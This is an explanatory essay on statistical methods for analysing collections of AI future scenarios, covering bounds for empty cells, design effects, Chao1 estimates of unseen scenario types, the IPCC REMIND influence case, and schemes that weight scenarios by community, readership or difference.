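Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derived this bound for small medical trials in which no patient suffers a particular side effect. In one of their examples, a cancer drug permanently damages hearing in up to 31 per cent of patients. If seven patients also receive a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, doctors can be 90 per cent confident that the true rate is below 31 per cent. That is enough to justify a larger trial, but it does not show that the treatment prevents hearing loss. *Missing data as data* gives a shortcut for large samples, the "rule of three", which puts the 95 per cent bound at 3/*n*, also 5 per cent for 60 scenarios. Lowering the bound to 1 per cent would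 take 299 independent scenarios.

AI scenarios are rarely independent. Suppose that the 60 come from 12 source communities with five scenarios each, and that scenarios from the same community have a correlation of 0.6 on the variable in question. A correlation of 0 would make them as different as scenarios from separate communities, while a correlation of 1 would make all five the same. The loss of information follows from the variance, a measure of how much a result would differ from one sample to the next:

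1. Score each scenario 1 if it shows the outcome and 0 if it does not, and call the variance of a single score *V*.
2. For five independent scenarios, the variance of the total score is 5*V*.
3. If the scenarios are correlated, each scenario also adds 0.6*V* for every other one in its group. That makes 5 × 4 = 20 additions, or 12*V*, and brings the variance to 17*V*.
4. This is 17/5 = 3.4 times the variance for independent scenarios. The 60 scenarios are therefore worth 60/3.4 = 17.6 independent ones.

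With 17.6 in place of 60, the bound becomes 1 − 0.05^(1/17.6), or about 16 per cent, so that future could account for up to 78 of the 500 texts.

Statisticians call the factor of 3.4 the design effect. For groups of *m* members with a within-group correlation of ρ, it is 1 + ρ(*m* − 1). Killip, Mahfoud and Pearce (2004), in *What Is an Intracluster Correlation Coefficient?*, explain it with a trial in which four doctors each recruit 32 patients. Patients who share a doctor tend to be slightly similar. With a correlation of only 0.017, the 128 patients provide as much information as about 84 independent patients.

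Killip and her co-authors report that correlations in studies of people usually lie between 0.01 and 0.02, far below the hypothetical 0.6. A high value is more plausible for scenarios than for patients' symptoms, because scenarios can be drafted together. Nobody appears to have measured the correlation among scenarios, so the researcher should publish the bound for several possible values of it.

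| Correlation within communities | What the 60 scenarios are worth | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 4.9% |
| 0.02 | 55.6 | 5.2% |
| 0.2 | 33.3 | 8.6% |
| 0.6 | 17.6 | 15.6% |
| 1 | 12 | 22.1% |

She cannot estimate the correlation from the empty cell, because all 60 scores are zero and so don't vary. She could get a rough figure from a related variable on which the scenarios differ.

The formula also shows that she would gain more by adding new communities than by taking more texts from the same 12. If she doubled the collection by taking ten scenarios from each of the original communities, the 120 texts would be worth fewer than 19 independent ones, and no number of texts from those communities could be worth more than 20 (12/0.6). If she instead added 12 new communities with five scenarios each, the 120 texts would be worth 35, and the bound would fall to about 8 per cent.

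CDC's *Reliability of Estimates*, guidance for analysts of a US national health survey, makes the same substitution, putting the effective sample size into the exact formula for a percentage. It also includes a correction for surveys with few groups, which would raise the bound here from 16 to about 18 per cent. Under the publication standards it describes, the agency's statisticians must withhold any percentage with an effective sample size below 30, which would include any based on these 60 scenarios.

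All these figures assume random draws, which an ensemble of opportunity does not provide, so the real uncertainty is larger. The exception is a nearly complete collection. *Missing data as data* compares a city where 99 per cent of residents report no burglaries with one where only 10 per cent have reported at all. The reports from the first city are much better evidence that burglary is rare. If the literature held 500 scenarios and the researcher had coded a random 450, the chance that she had missed both of two texts about the same future would be only about 1 per cent.

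### Leaving one community out

If the Herfindahl-Hirschman index is high, the researcher should remove the largest community and count again. In another invented collection of 100 scenarios, 60 come from one community. Society adopts AI slowly in 3 of those 60 and in 16 of the other 40, so removing the largest community raises the share of slow-adoption scenarios from 19% to 40%.

| | Scenarios | Slow adoption | Share |
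|---|---|---|---|
| Largest community | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Everybody else | 40 | 16 | 40% |
| Whole collection | 100 | 19 | 19% |

Removing the largest community's 60 scenarios raises the share that expect slow adoption from 19 to 40 per cent. Removing 60 scenarios at random would usually leave a share between 10 and 28 per cent, so the rise is too large to be explained by the collection shrinking. A report that "only a fifth of scenarios expect slow adoption" would mostly describe how much one community had published.

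That does not make 40 per cent the correct figure, because the large community's texts belong to the literature too. The researcher should publish both figures and repeat the exercise for every other community, including the small ones.

Removing texts cannot fill an empty cell, so this test works differently for gaps. If the large community holds a theory that rules out a combination, its 60 scenarios are no evidence about whether anybody else has described that combination, and only the other 40 count. Even if all 40 were independent, the upper bound would be about 7 per cent, compared with 3 per cent for the full 100. The researcher should also list the cells that become empty when a community is removed. Only that community describes those futures, so a slightly different search might have missed them.

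### Types of future not yet seen

The Chao1 estimator, a method related to capture-recapture, estimates the minimum number of *types* of text that a search has missed. Ecologists use it to count species, but the types can also be cells on a gap map.

Suppose that 30 of the 64 cells contain at least one scenario. Twelve of these cells contain exactly one, and six contain exactly two. Writing f₁ for the number of types seen once and f₂ for the number seen twice, the estimate is:

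unseen types ≥ f₁² / (2f₂) = 12² / (2 × 6) = 12

At least 42 types therefore exist in the literature, and the collection contains at most 71 per cent of them. Of the 34 empty cells, at least 12 are probably only apparent gaps. The method does not identify which 12, and it counts only futures that somebody has written down.

If the researcher found many types only once, there are probably others just as rare that she did not find at all. The formula estimates how many. If a type appears on average λ times in collections of this size, it will appear in a given collection zero times with probability e^−λ, once with probability λe^−λ and twice with probability λ²e^−λ/2. Adding up each probability over all types gives the expected number of types found zero times (f₀), once (f₁) and twice (f₂). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, f₁² cannot exceed f₀ × 2f₂ for these expected values, so f₀ must be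 at least f₁²/(2f₂). The estimate is a minimum because some unseen types may be much rarer than the ones seen once.

Kestemont, Karsdorp and colleagues (2022), in *Forgotten Books*, used the method to estimate how much medieval literature has been lost. They treated each heroic or chivalric tale as a species and each surviving manuscript as a sighting. They counted 799 tales in 3,648 manuscripts across six languages. Of these tales, 326 survive in one manuscript and 143 in two. The formula gives at least 372 lost tales, which brings the total to at least about 1,170, so at most 68 per cent survive. The estimated survival rate ranged from 39 per cent for English to 81 per cent for Irish.

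Camps, Randon-Furling and Godreau (2025), in *On the Transmission of Texts*, simulated centuries of copying and destruction and estimated that 40 to 50 per cent of French chivalric tales survive, somewhat less than the 53.5 per cent that Chao1 had given as the maximum. When they applied Chao1 to their simulated manuscripts, where the true losses were known, it overstated survival about twofold. They attribute this to the simulation's unrealistic distribution of copies among tales. Still, "at least 12" may be well below the true number.

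Chao1 assumes that the researcher finds each text independently and assigns it to the right type. Kestemont and colleagues could largely accept the first assumption because copies of one tale rarely cluster in one library, but AI scenarios do cluster. If a community publishes the same future five times, the cell looks well established even though only one group has described it. That reduces the number of types seen once and makes the estimate too low.

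*Knowing when to stop* (Hajič and Moss, 2025) addresses a similar problem with medieval chant by counting the sources that contain a chant, not the number of times it appears, so a chant that one manuscript uses twice counts as seen once. The researcher can likewise count the communities represented in each cell instead of the scenarios. Suppose that in four of the six cells with two scenarios, both come from one community, and that four of the fuller cells represent just two communities each. Then f₁ rises to 16, f₂ stays at 6, and the minimum number of unseen types rises from 12 to 21.

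Coding errors, by contrast, raise the estimate. If three of the 12 types seen once existed only because a coder put a text in the wrong cell, correcting those errors would lower the estimate from 12 to about 7. It is worth having a second coder check every cell that contains a single text.

Hajič and Moss also tracked how often cataloguers added a chant that the database did not yet contain. Between 1993 and 2020, about 5 per cent of the chants added were new in this sense, and the rate showed no sign of falling. A researcher can keep the same record for each batch of scenarios. A falling rate suggests that she is running out of new types, but only in the kind of source she is searching. For example, she might find nothing new in 50 think-tank reports, then fill three empty cells from the first five novels she reads.

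### What one climate model did to a headline number

The IPCC's emissions scenarios show that these effects can be large in a real collection. Most come from integrated assessment models, computer models that link the economy, energy and land use with the climate. Research teams submitted 2,304 global scenarios for the IPCC's Sixth Assessment Report, and 1,202 of them passed the checks and received a climate assessment. The submissions came from more than 50 models, but those 1,202 came from only 13. Sognnaes and Peters (2025), in *Influence of individual models and studies on quantitative mitigation findings*, found that four of these models had supplied two thirds of the scenarios.

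They then left out each model and each study in turn and recalculated 27 of the medians in the report's summary for policymakers. REMIND, the model with the most scenarios, had the largest influence. It had produced 41 of the 97 scenarios that keep warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot.

| Median for 1.5 °C scenarios | All models | Without REMIND |
|---|---|---|
| Cut in greenhouse gas emissions by 2030 | 43% | 50% |
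| Cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2030 | 48% | 56% |
| Cut in coal use by 2050 | 95% | 83% |
| Cut in gas use by 2050 | 43% | 29% |
| Year in which emissions peak | 2020 | 2020 |

Governments wrote the target of a 43 per cent cut into the agreement from the 2022 climate summit in Sharm el-Sheikh. If the REMIND team had submitted nothing, the same calculation would have produced a target of 50 per cent.

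Removing REMIND's scenarios changes the median, the middle value of the 97 scenarios, because REMIND's scenarios reduce emissions more slowly than most at first and faster later. For 2030, most of them show smaller cuts than the median, so the median of the remaining 56 shows a larger cut. For coal, the change is about as large as the difference between the medians for 1.5 °C and 2 °C. A reader comparing the two targets could therefore mistake a difference caused by one model for a difference caused by the targets.

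How much a source moves a median depends on both how many scenarios it supplies and how far they lie from the rest. The model MESSAGE supplied 20 of the 97 scenarios, the second-largest number, but removing it changes most results very little. The two models with the most scenarios happen to lie close to the middle on the year in which carbon dioxide emissions reach net zero, so removing either hardly changes the median year.

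In one set of 97 scenarios, the median year for reaching net-zero greenhouse gas emissions depends heavily on how a single study, ENGAGE, was set up. ENGAGE supplied 25 of the scenarios, and many of these do not reach net zero before 2100 because of the study's setup. Leaving the study out moves the median from 2098 to 2084. A researcher who had marked its scenarios "set by the rules", as one would mark contest entries, would have seen the problem before calculating anything.

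### Why the database looks as it does

The uneven numbers follow from how the IPCC collects scenarios. Nappo explains that a submission needs only to cover some basic indicators and agree with past observations, and that there is no limit on how many scenarios can come from one model. The IPCC keeps the requirements this loose because it has to remain neutral on policy, so that its authors don't have to decide whose scenarios or research questions deserve a place.

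Critics reply that accepting everything also favours some contributors. *AR6 scenarios database* (2023) argues that the IPCC's method benefits particular models and that the results may have limited statistical meaning. It proposes that researchers organise comparable sets of model runs around policy-relevant questions. Sognnaes and Peters co-wrote it, so the two papers are not independent criticisms. Their institute, CICERO, published a summary, *Uneven representation of scenarios in IPCC report can lead to biased recommendations*, which is not independent either. It adds that most of the models come from European institutions.

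Gusheva, Pfenninger and Lilliestam (2024) separately reached a related conclusion in *Past peak prominence*, which analysed all 33,585 references in six IPCC reports on limiting climate change. Research with integrated assessment models made up about 10 per cent of the references on average, between three and eight times its share of the wider literature on the subject. In the last four reports, the chapters that relied on it most made up 14 per cent of the chapters but received 29 per cent of the citations in the summaries for policymakers. On average, twelve researchers had written or co-written more than half of the modelling research cited in each report. The share of references to this research fell in the latest report, which suggests that the imbalance is shrinking.

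In the IPCC's defence, its report describes the scenarios as neither predictions nor forecasts, and one chapter warns that uncorrected statistics from the database can mislead. But the summary still presents medians, and a government looking for a target will find a single number easier to use than the warning. The median of 50 per cent without REMIND is no truer, because it just describes a different set of available scenarios. Reweighting the database also has its own problems.

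### Applying the climate test to stories

Sognnaes and Peters could run their test on thousands of results because modelling teams enter their numbers in a common template. Figures for coal in 2050, for example, are in the same units in every scenario. AI narratives have no such template. If a story mentions hospitals still using fax machines in 2035, a coder has to decide whether that counts as slow adoption. Researchers can't recalculate a median from stories, so they have to compare the share of stories coded with each value.

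Those shares depend on how she counts texts that don't mention the speed of adoption. In the collection where 19 of 100 scenarios show slow adoption, perhaps only 30 texts from the large community and 25 from the rest mention it. If she counts only those, removing the large community raises the share from 35 per cent (19 of 55) to 64 per cent (16 of 25), compared with a rise from 19 to 40 per cent when she counts every text. She should publish the number of "not stated" texts beside each share.

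Deciding what to remove is also harder for AI scenarios. Every climate scenario carries the name of its model, although Sognnaes and Peters still had to group different versions into 13 families. An AI scenario may have four authors, two funders and a hundred reviewers. The researcher can repeat the test under a narrow and a broad definition of the largest community. If slow adoption becomes much more common under both, the result does not depend on which definition she uses.

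A few AI scenarios include comparable numbers, such as the year in which AI automates coding or the growth in computing power for training. An analyst can calculate medians for these, then recalculate them with one community left out at a time, as in the climate study. But the results will describe only authors who give numbers, and two teams that borrowed the same estimate will appear to confirm each other.

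Coding adds a source of error that the climate test did not have. The researcher should have a second person code the same texts, without seeing the first set of codes, before she attributes a change to one community. If the first coder finds slow adoption in 16 of the 40 remaining scenarios and the second finds it in only eight, the share is 40 per cent by the first count and 20 per cent by the second. On the second coder's figures, removing the large community might have made almost no difference.

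## Whether influential or widely read scenarios should count for more

The researcher can give each scenario a *weight*, which sets how much it counts in her percentages, instead of leaving out a whole community. Every summary of a collection uses weights, even if nobody mentions them. Counting each scenario once gives them all a weight of 1, and excluding a scenario gives it a weight of 0.

### Four schemes and the questions they answer

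Suppose a collection holds ten scenarios from three communities. The first community wrote six, all with fast AI progress. The second wrote three and the third wrote one, all with slow progress. One of the fast scenarios has a million readers, and the other nine scenarios have 10,000 each. On the gap map, the six fast scenarios occupy two cells and the four slow ones occupy three.

| Scheme | Question it answers | Share with slow progress |
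|---|---|---|
| Equal weight per scenario | What have people written? | 40% (4 of 10) |
| Equal weight per community | What do distinct groups think? | 67% (2 of 3) |
| Weight by readership or influence | What have people come across? | 4% (40,000 of 1,090,000 readers) |
| Weight by difference from other texts | What range of futures exists? | 60% (3 of 5 cells) |

The last row uses the simplest version of weighting by difference, which gives every occupied cell the same total weight. All four percentages are correct, but each answers a different question.

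If every scenario has equal weight, a group can raise its share by publishing more. Giving each community equal weight prevents this, but then a lone blogger counts as much as an institute with a dozen teams. The shares also change whenever the researcher merges two communities or splits one.

She also has to divide a community's weight among its texts, which may have different purposes. The AI Futures Project calls *AI 2040* a recommendation, not a prediction. If she splits the group's weight equally among all its scenarios, the release of *AI 2040* in July 2026 reduces the weight of *AI 2027*, even though nobody had changed their mind about *AI 2027*. She should include the recommendation in a summary of the futures that groups have described, but not in a summary of what they expect to happen.

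### What people write and what they read

For decades, linguists building a corpus to study a language have faced the same choice of whether to sample what people write and say or what they read and hear. Atkins, Clear and Ostler describe this problem in "Corpus design criteria" (1992), which the textbook chapter *Unit 11 Corpus representativeness and balance* reprints in part. They warn that sampling what people read gives "tremendous weight to a tiny proportion of the writers". Millions of people read tabloid newspapers, but few linguists would accept tabloid prose as a sample of how any of its readers write. Sampling what people write brings in many texts with only one or two readers, such as private letters.

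The three linguists argue that, strictly, only what people produce defines the language under study. But nobody can collect a representative sample of everything people say and write, so they advise compilers to consider both what people produce and what they read and hear when judging texts.

Douglas Biber's "Representativeness in corpus design" (1993), excerpted in the same chapter, instead defines a representative sample as one that covers the full range of variation in the target population. Geoffrey Leech's test from 1991, as *Unit 2 Representativeness, balance and sampling* reports it, is whether findings from the corpus hold for the language as a whole. The two tests can favour different collections. A collection with one scenario of every kind would pass Biber's test because it covers the full range of AI futures, but it would fail Leech's because its percentages could not be generalised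 to published scenarios as a whole.

Biber's examples show that the choice of sampling frame can determine whether widely read texts count for more, even if nobody discusses readers. Two well-known corpora cover English texts printed in 1961, one American and one British. The British team sampled books from the national bibliography, which lists a bestseller once, just like a book that hardly anyone bought. The American team used the holdings of two libraries in Providence, Rhode Island. Libraries tend to buy books they expect people to borrow, so this frame probably favoured widely read books a little.

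A gap map of everything published shows what authors have imagined, so readership shouldn't affect it. Readership does matter for a map of the scenarios the public has encountered. But even the first map will over-represent famous texts because, as Atkins, Clear and Ostler point out, widely read texts are easier to find. Suppose 20 famous scenarios and 80 obscure ones exist, and a search finds all of the famous ones and half of the others. Famous scenarios then make up 33 per cent of the collection but only 20 per cent of the literature. To describe what people have written, the researcher would have to count each obscure scenario she found twice. In practice she won't know how many she missed, but she can at least avoid giving famous scenarios extra weight.

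### One famous scenario among fifty

Suppose one scenario in a collection of 50 has 1,000,000 readers and the other 49 have 10,000 each. Weighting by readership would give that one scenario 67 per cent of the total weight.

The effective number of scenarios is the square of the summed weights divided by the sum of the squared weights:

1,490,000² / (1,000,000² + 49 × 10,000²) = 2.2

Weighting by readership makes the collection as concentrated as one with 2.2 equally weighted scenarios. The 2.2 is 1 divided by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index of the weights. The same formula gives 50 for 50 equal weights, even if one team wrote every text, because it measures only how uneven the weights are.

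With weights this uneven, a single text can decide the result. If 25 of the 50 scenarios show fast progress, the share weighted by readership is 83 per cent when the famous scenario is among them and 17 per cent when it isn't. A coder who misreads that one text would reverse the weighted finding.

The total also counts readings rather than people. If the same 10,000 enthusiasts read all 50 scenarios, there are only a million readers, and 99 per cent of them have read only the famous scenario, even though the other 49 receive a third of the weight. Only a survey of readers could show how much the readerships overlap.

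A compiler could reduce the famous scenario's share by weighting each scenario by the square root of its readership, which cuts that share to 17 per cent and raises the effective number to 23. Using logarithms instead cuts it to 3 per cent, almost the same as equal weighting. But a share of the square roots of readers does not answer any of the four questions, and the texts give a compiler no basis for choosing among these weightings.

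### How many people *AI 2027* reached

*AI 2027* is a good test of readership weights because its authors have published several audience figures. A few weeks after its release in April 2025, the AI Futures Project reported that almost a million people had visited the website and that 166,000 had watched one long interview about it. By November 2026, the newsletter that Kokotajlo runs for the group had more than 29,000 subscribers. The table shows what happens if each of these figures replaces the famous scenario's million readers in the collection of 50.

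| Figure used for *AI 2027* | Audience | Share of the weight | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website visitors in the first weeks | Almost 1,000,000 | 67% | 2.2 |
| Viewers of one interview | 166,000 | 25% | 13 |
| Newsletter subscribers | Over 29,000 | 6% | 47 |

None of these is a count of readers. The first includes people who left after a paragraph, and it stops within weeks of publication. It may also miss some people who read the PDF or heard the audio version elsewhere. Interview viewers heard the argument but may never have opened the text. Newsletter subscribers have shown lasting interest in the group, but not necessarily in this scenario.

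Visitor numbers also can't show which future people read. The AI Futures Project says it finished one ending and then added a more hopeful branch from roughly the same starting point. If most visitors read only one ending, splitting the million visitors equally between the two would misstate what they read. Several Chinese-language articles about the scenario left out China and its race with the United States, so a coder working from the original would record a rivalry that readers of those articles never saw.

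Comparing scenarios is harder still, because publishers count different things. Stanford HAI (2025), Stanford University's institute for human-centred AI, reports 467,851 website views and 114,497 downloads for its 2025 *AI Index*, an annual collection of data about AI. A researcher who used views for one publication and downloads for another could make the first appear four times as widely read, even if both had the same number of readers. Views can also exceed visitors, since one person can account for several.

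Other measures have different blind spots:

| Measure | What it records | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Forum votes | Approval from registered members | Readers who don't vote, and everyone outside the forum |
| Citations | Use by other authors | Readers who don't publish, and whether the citing author agrees |
| Book sales | Copies bought | Library loans, free texts and whether buyers read the book |
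| Film audiences | Tickets, revenue or viewings | Whether viewers took the film as a view of the future |
| Mentions by officials | Public attention from decision-makers | Private use, and whether the official agreed |

Votes can be far fewer than readers. The newsletter post that announced *AI 2040* shows 200 likes, fewer than one for every hundred subscribers the newsletter had later that year. Film audiences, by contrast, can be far larger than readerships. If the researcher added one film with 20 million viewers to the original collection of 50, it would take 93 per cent of the weight. The famous text would fall to 5 per cent, and her summary of AI scenarios would mostly describe the film. This is another reason to keep fiction and reports on separate maps.

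Citations are better evidence of how specialists use a scenario. Sarma and colleagues cite *AI 2027* as the most detailed public account of one of three positions, the view that scaling up current methods could bring AGI as soon as the late 2020s. Their report describes the position without endorsing any forecast. They also thank Kokotajlo for feedback, so the citation is weak evidence that the scenario reached people outside its authors' network.

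There is some evidence that policymakers paid attention to the scenario, but not much. Team members gave a talk at the Federation of American Scientists in the first weeks, and Kokotajlo later testified to a Senate subcommittee. These events show that people with some influence on policy listened to the authors, but not that anyone changed a plan because of the scenario. The UK government's scenarios may have far fewer readers, but departments have reportedly stress-tested policies against them, which is a stronger reason to give them weight in a collection meant to show what decision-makers use.

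Readership is also a poor guide to how likely a future is. In *Introducing AI 2027*, Scott Alexander describes his role as partly publicity and hopes that his "celebrity" will draw attention to Kokotajlo's ideas. Some of the million visitors therefore came because they follow a popular blogger. Alexander also suggests treating the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which means there is about a one-in-five chance that events move at least that quickly. Giving the story 67 per cent of the weight would be reasonable in a summary of what people have read, but not in a summary of what experts, or even its own authors, expect.

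Because these measures are so rough, it is safer to sort scenarios into broad bands, such as under 10,000 readers, 10,000 to 100,000, and more than 100,000. She can then draw a map for each band instead of weighting scenarios by doubtful numbers. *AI 2027* would be in the top band by visitors or interview viewers, and in the middle band by subscribers.

### Weighting by difference, step by step

Beath and colleagues built their formula for the climate database, where a few models supply most of the scenarios. Each scenario's weight is its relevance times its quality, divided by its similarity to the rest.

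1. **Relevance** runs from 0 to 1 and depends on the question. To study the 1.5 °C scenarios with little or no overshoot, the team gave those 97 a relevance of 1 and all others 0.
2. **Quality** also runs from 0 to 1. One version rewards scenarios whose figures for recent years are close to actual emissions and energy use.
3. **Similarity**, written *D*, starts at 1 for the scenario itself. Every other scenario then adds an amount between 0 and 1, which is larger the closer the two are.
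4. A scenario unlike any other has a *D* of about 1 and keeps its full weight. If it has one exact copy and nothing else resembles it, *D* is 2, so each copy gets half and the pair counts as one.

For a single variable, another scenario adds exp(−*S*²/σ²), where *S* is the distance between the two scenarios and σ is a radius that sets how close they must be to count as similar. With several variables, the formula takes a weighted average of these amounts.

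The choice of radius is a judgement. A very small radius reduces the weight of near-copies only, while a very large one treats all scenarios as similar and reduces all their weights, so the percentages hardly change. The team based its radius on how far apart different climate models are when they run the same scenario. It also cut its list of variables from 15 to eight for the main results, because several moved together. Carbon dioxide emissions and coal use, for example, partly measure the same thing.

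Giving more weight to scenarios that differ more from the others moved the median year in which the 1.5 °C scenarios reach net-zero greenhouse gas emissions from 2098 to 2088. The shift was much smaller, from 2071 to 2068, among the 50 scenarios that reach net zero this century, and the median year for carbon dioxide alone hardly changed. Among the high-overshoot scenarios, the lowest weights went to five versions of the same scenario that differ mainly in their carbon budgets.

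Concentration, measured by the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, fell by 8 to 9 per cent across models. Across projects it fell by 11 per cent for the 1.5 °C scenarios and 6 per cent for those with a high overshoot. These changes are modest, since in the earlier example of five source communities with an index of 0.30, an 11 per cent fall would raise the effective number only from 3.3 to 3.7.

In the paper's supplement, Beath and colleagues tested the choices behind these numbers by trying four ways of weighting the variables, each with five radii. The earlier net-zero year appeared every time. But under almost all the settings, reweighting made the scenarios more concentrated by type of climate policy, even as it usually reduced the dominance of the largest models and projects.

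### The formula applied to coded texts

AI scenarios have codes instead of time series, but the researcher can measure distance as the share of variables on which two scenarios differ. Suppose she codes four scenarios on speed, control, adoption and war. W and X have identical codes, Y differs from them on one variable, and Z differs from them on all four. She sets the radius at 0.25, or one variable in four, and gives every scenario a relevance and quality of 1.

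For W, she starts with 1 for the scenario itself and adds 1 for its copy X. Y is at a distance of 0.25, so it adds exp(−0.25²/0.25²) = exp(−1) = 0.37, and Z adds almost nothing. *D* is therefore 2.37, and W's weight is 1/2.37 = 0.42.

| Scenario | *D* | Weight | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | 2.37 | 0.42 | 17% |
| X | 2.37 | 0.42 | 17% |
| Y | 1.74 | 0.58 | 24% |
| Z | 1.00 | 1.00 | 41% |

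With equal weights, each scenario would have had 25 per cent. If a text leaves a variable unstated, she can compare the pair on the others, much as Beath and colleagues suggest rescaling the weights when a climate scenario lacks a variable.

Relevance is easy to score. A scenario that doesn't mention adoption gets 0 for a question about adoption, and so does an entry to a contest whose rules fixed the answer. Quality is harder to score, because a story set in 2040 gives few figures for recent years that she could check. She could use the plausibility scores from her named raters instead. If they gave Z a score of 0.5, its share would fall from 41 to 26 per cent.

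Coding errors matter more under this scheme. If a coder gets one variable wrong for X, other than the one on which Y differs, X no longer looks like a copy of W and its weight rises by about 70 per cent. A second coder should therefore check the scenarios with the highest weights first.

### Objections to weighting

Reweighting doesn't fill any gaps in the collection, and Beath and colleagues warn that it can inspire a new kind of overconfidence. Uneven weights can also weaken the evidence for a gap. If none of 50 equally weighted, independent scenarios shows a certain future, that future could still make up as much as about 6 per cent of the literature. Using the effective number of 2.2 in the same formula gives a rough upper bound of 74 per cent for its share of all reading. A share that large is possible because one overlooked text with several million readers could have a larger audience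 than the whole collection. Gap maps should therefore use plain counts, and weights should be used only for percentages.

Weighting for difference also gives odd texts more weight. Beath and colleagues expect it to favour scenarios that challenge conventional thinking, which may be useful, but also ones with technologies "at the boundaries of realism". They add that it could encourage people to write such scenarios. AI-written texts would make this easy to exploit. The earlier collection of 100 scenarios occupied 30 of 64 cells, so someone could add 34 machine-written stories, one for each empty cell. These would make up 25 per cent of the texts but carry 53 per cent of the weight if every occupied cell counted equally.

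Counting everything generated from one prompt as a single source would stop the crudest version of this. The formula's built-in protection is its quality score, but that has the same problem as plausibility tests, so the researcher should again publish her results with and without the score.

The formula also treats independent agreement like copying. If two teams that have never met describe the same future, their agreement may be informative, but each scenario still loses half its weight. Beath and colleagues acknowledge that near-identical scenarios from different models may not be redundant. For AI scenarios, the researcher could count similarity only between texts from the same community. W and X would then reduce each other's weight if one team wrote both, but not if unconnected teams wrote them.

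The freedom to choose weights is the most serious difficulty for readers of the results. Beath and colleagues warn that interested parties could pick weights to suit "a preferred narrative". Sognnaes and Peters show how much freedom there is to do this by trying equal weights per study and per model on the same 97 climate scenarios.

| Weighting | Median year of net-zero greenhouse gases |
|---|---|
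| Equal per scenario | 2098 |
| Equal per study | 2085 |
| Equal per model | After 2100 |
| By difference (Beath and colleagues) | 2088 |

Weighting by study and weighting by model shift the date in opposite directions because the largest study and the largest model lie on opposite sides of the median. Both schemes sound fair, so someone who wanted an earlier or later date could defend whichever scheme produced it.

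Sognnaes and Peters conclude that weighting is not a straightforward solution. Pollsters can correct a sample that has too few young people because they know the age distribution of the population. Nobody knows the equivalent distribution for climate scenarios, or even whether the population should be every published scenario or every plausible one. Giving each model equal weight may also discard real variation, since researchers can use one model to answer different questions in different studies. Sognnaes and Peters prefer showing full ranges and explaining how the results depend on assumptions.

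Their argument applies at least as strongly to AI scenarios, which have no standard template and no agreed list of communities. But it doesn't justify simply giving every scenario equal weight, which Sognnaes and Peters call easy but not neutral because it favours whoever submitted the most scenarios. Compilers also weight scenarios without calling it weighting. An earlier IPCC report left 13 nearly identical scenarios from one modelling group out of its emissions statistics but kept them for other purposes, which amounts to a weight of 0 for one question and 1 for another. A written formula at least lets readers see and dispute such decisions.

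Naming the target population removes some of a researcher's freedom to choose weights. She can rule out weighting by community if she wants to know which scenarios the public has encountered, or by page views if she wants to know what distinct groups think. She should choose her main scheme, and the rule for any radius or quality score, before she sees the results. She should then publish the percentages under the other schemes beside the main one, along with her coding sheet so that others can try their own weights.

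In the collection of ten scenarios, the share showing slow progress ranges from 4 to 67 per cent across the four weighting schemes, so the compiler can't say whether it is a minority view without saying which question she is answering. If a share stayed between 60 and 70 per cent under all four schemes, she could report a majority without first deciding which texts should count for more.
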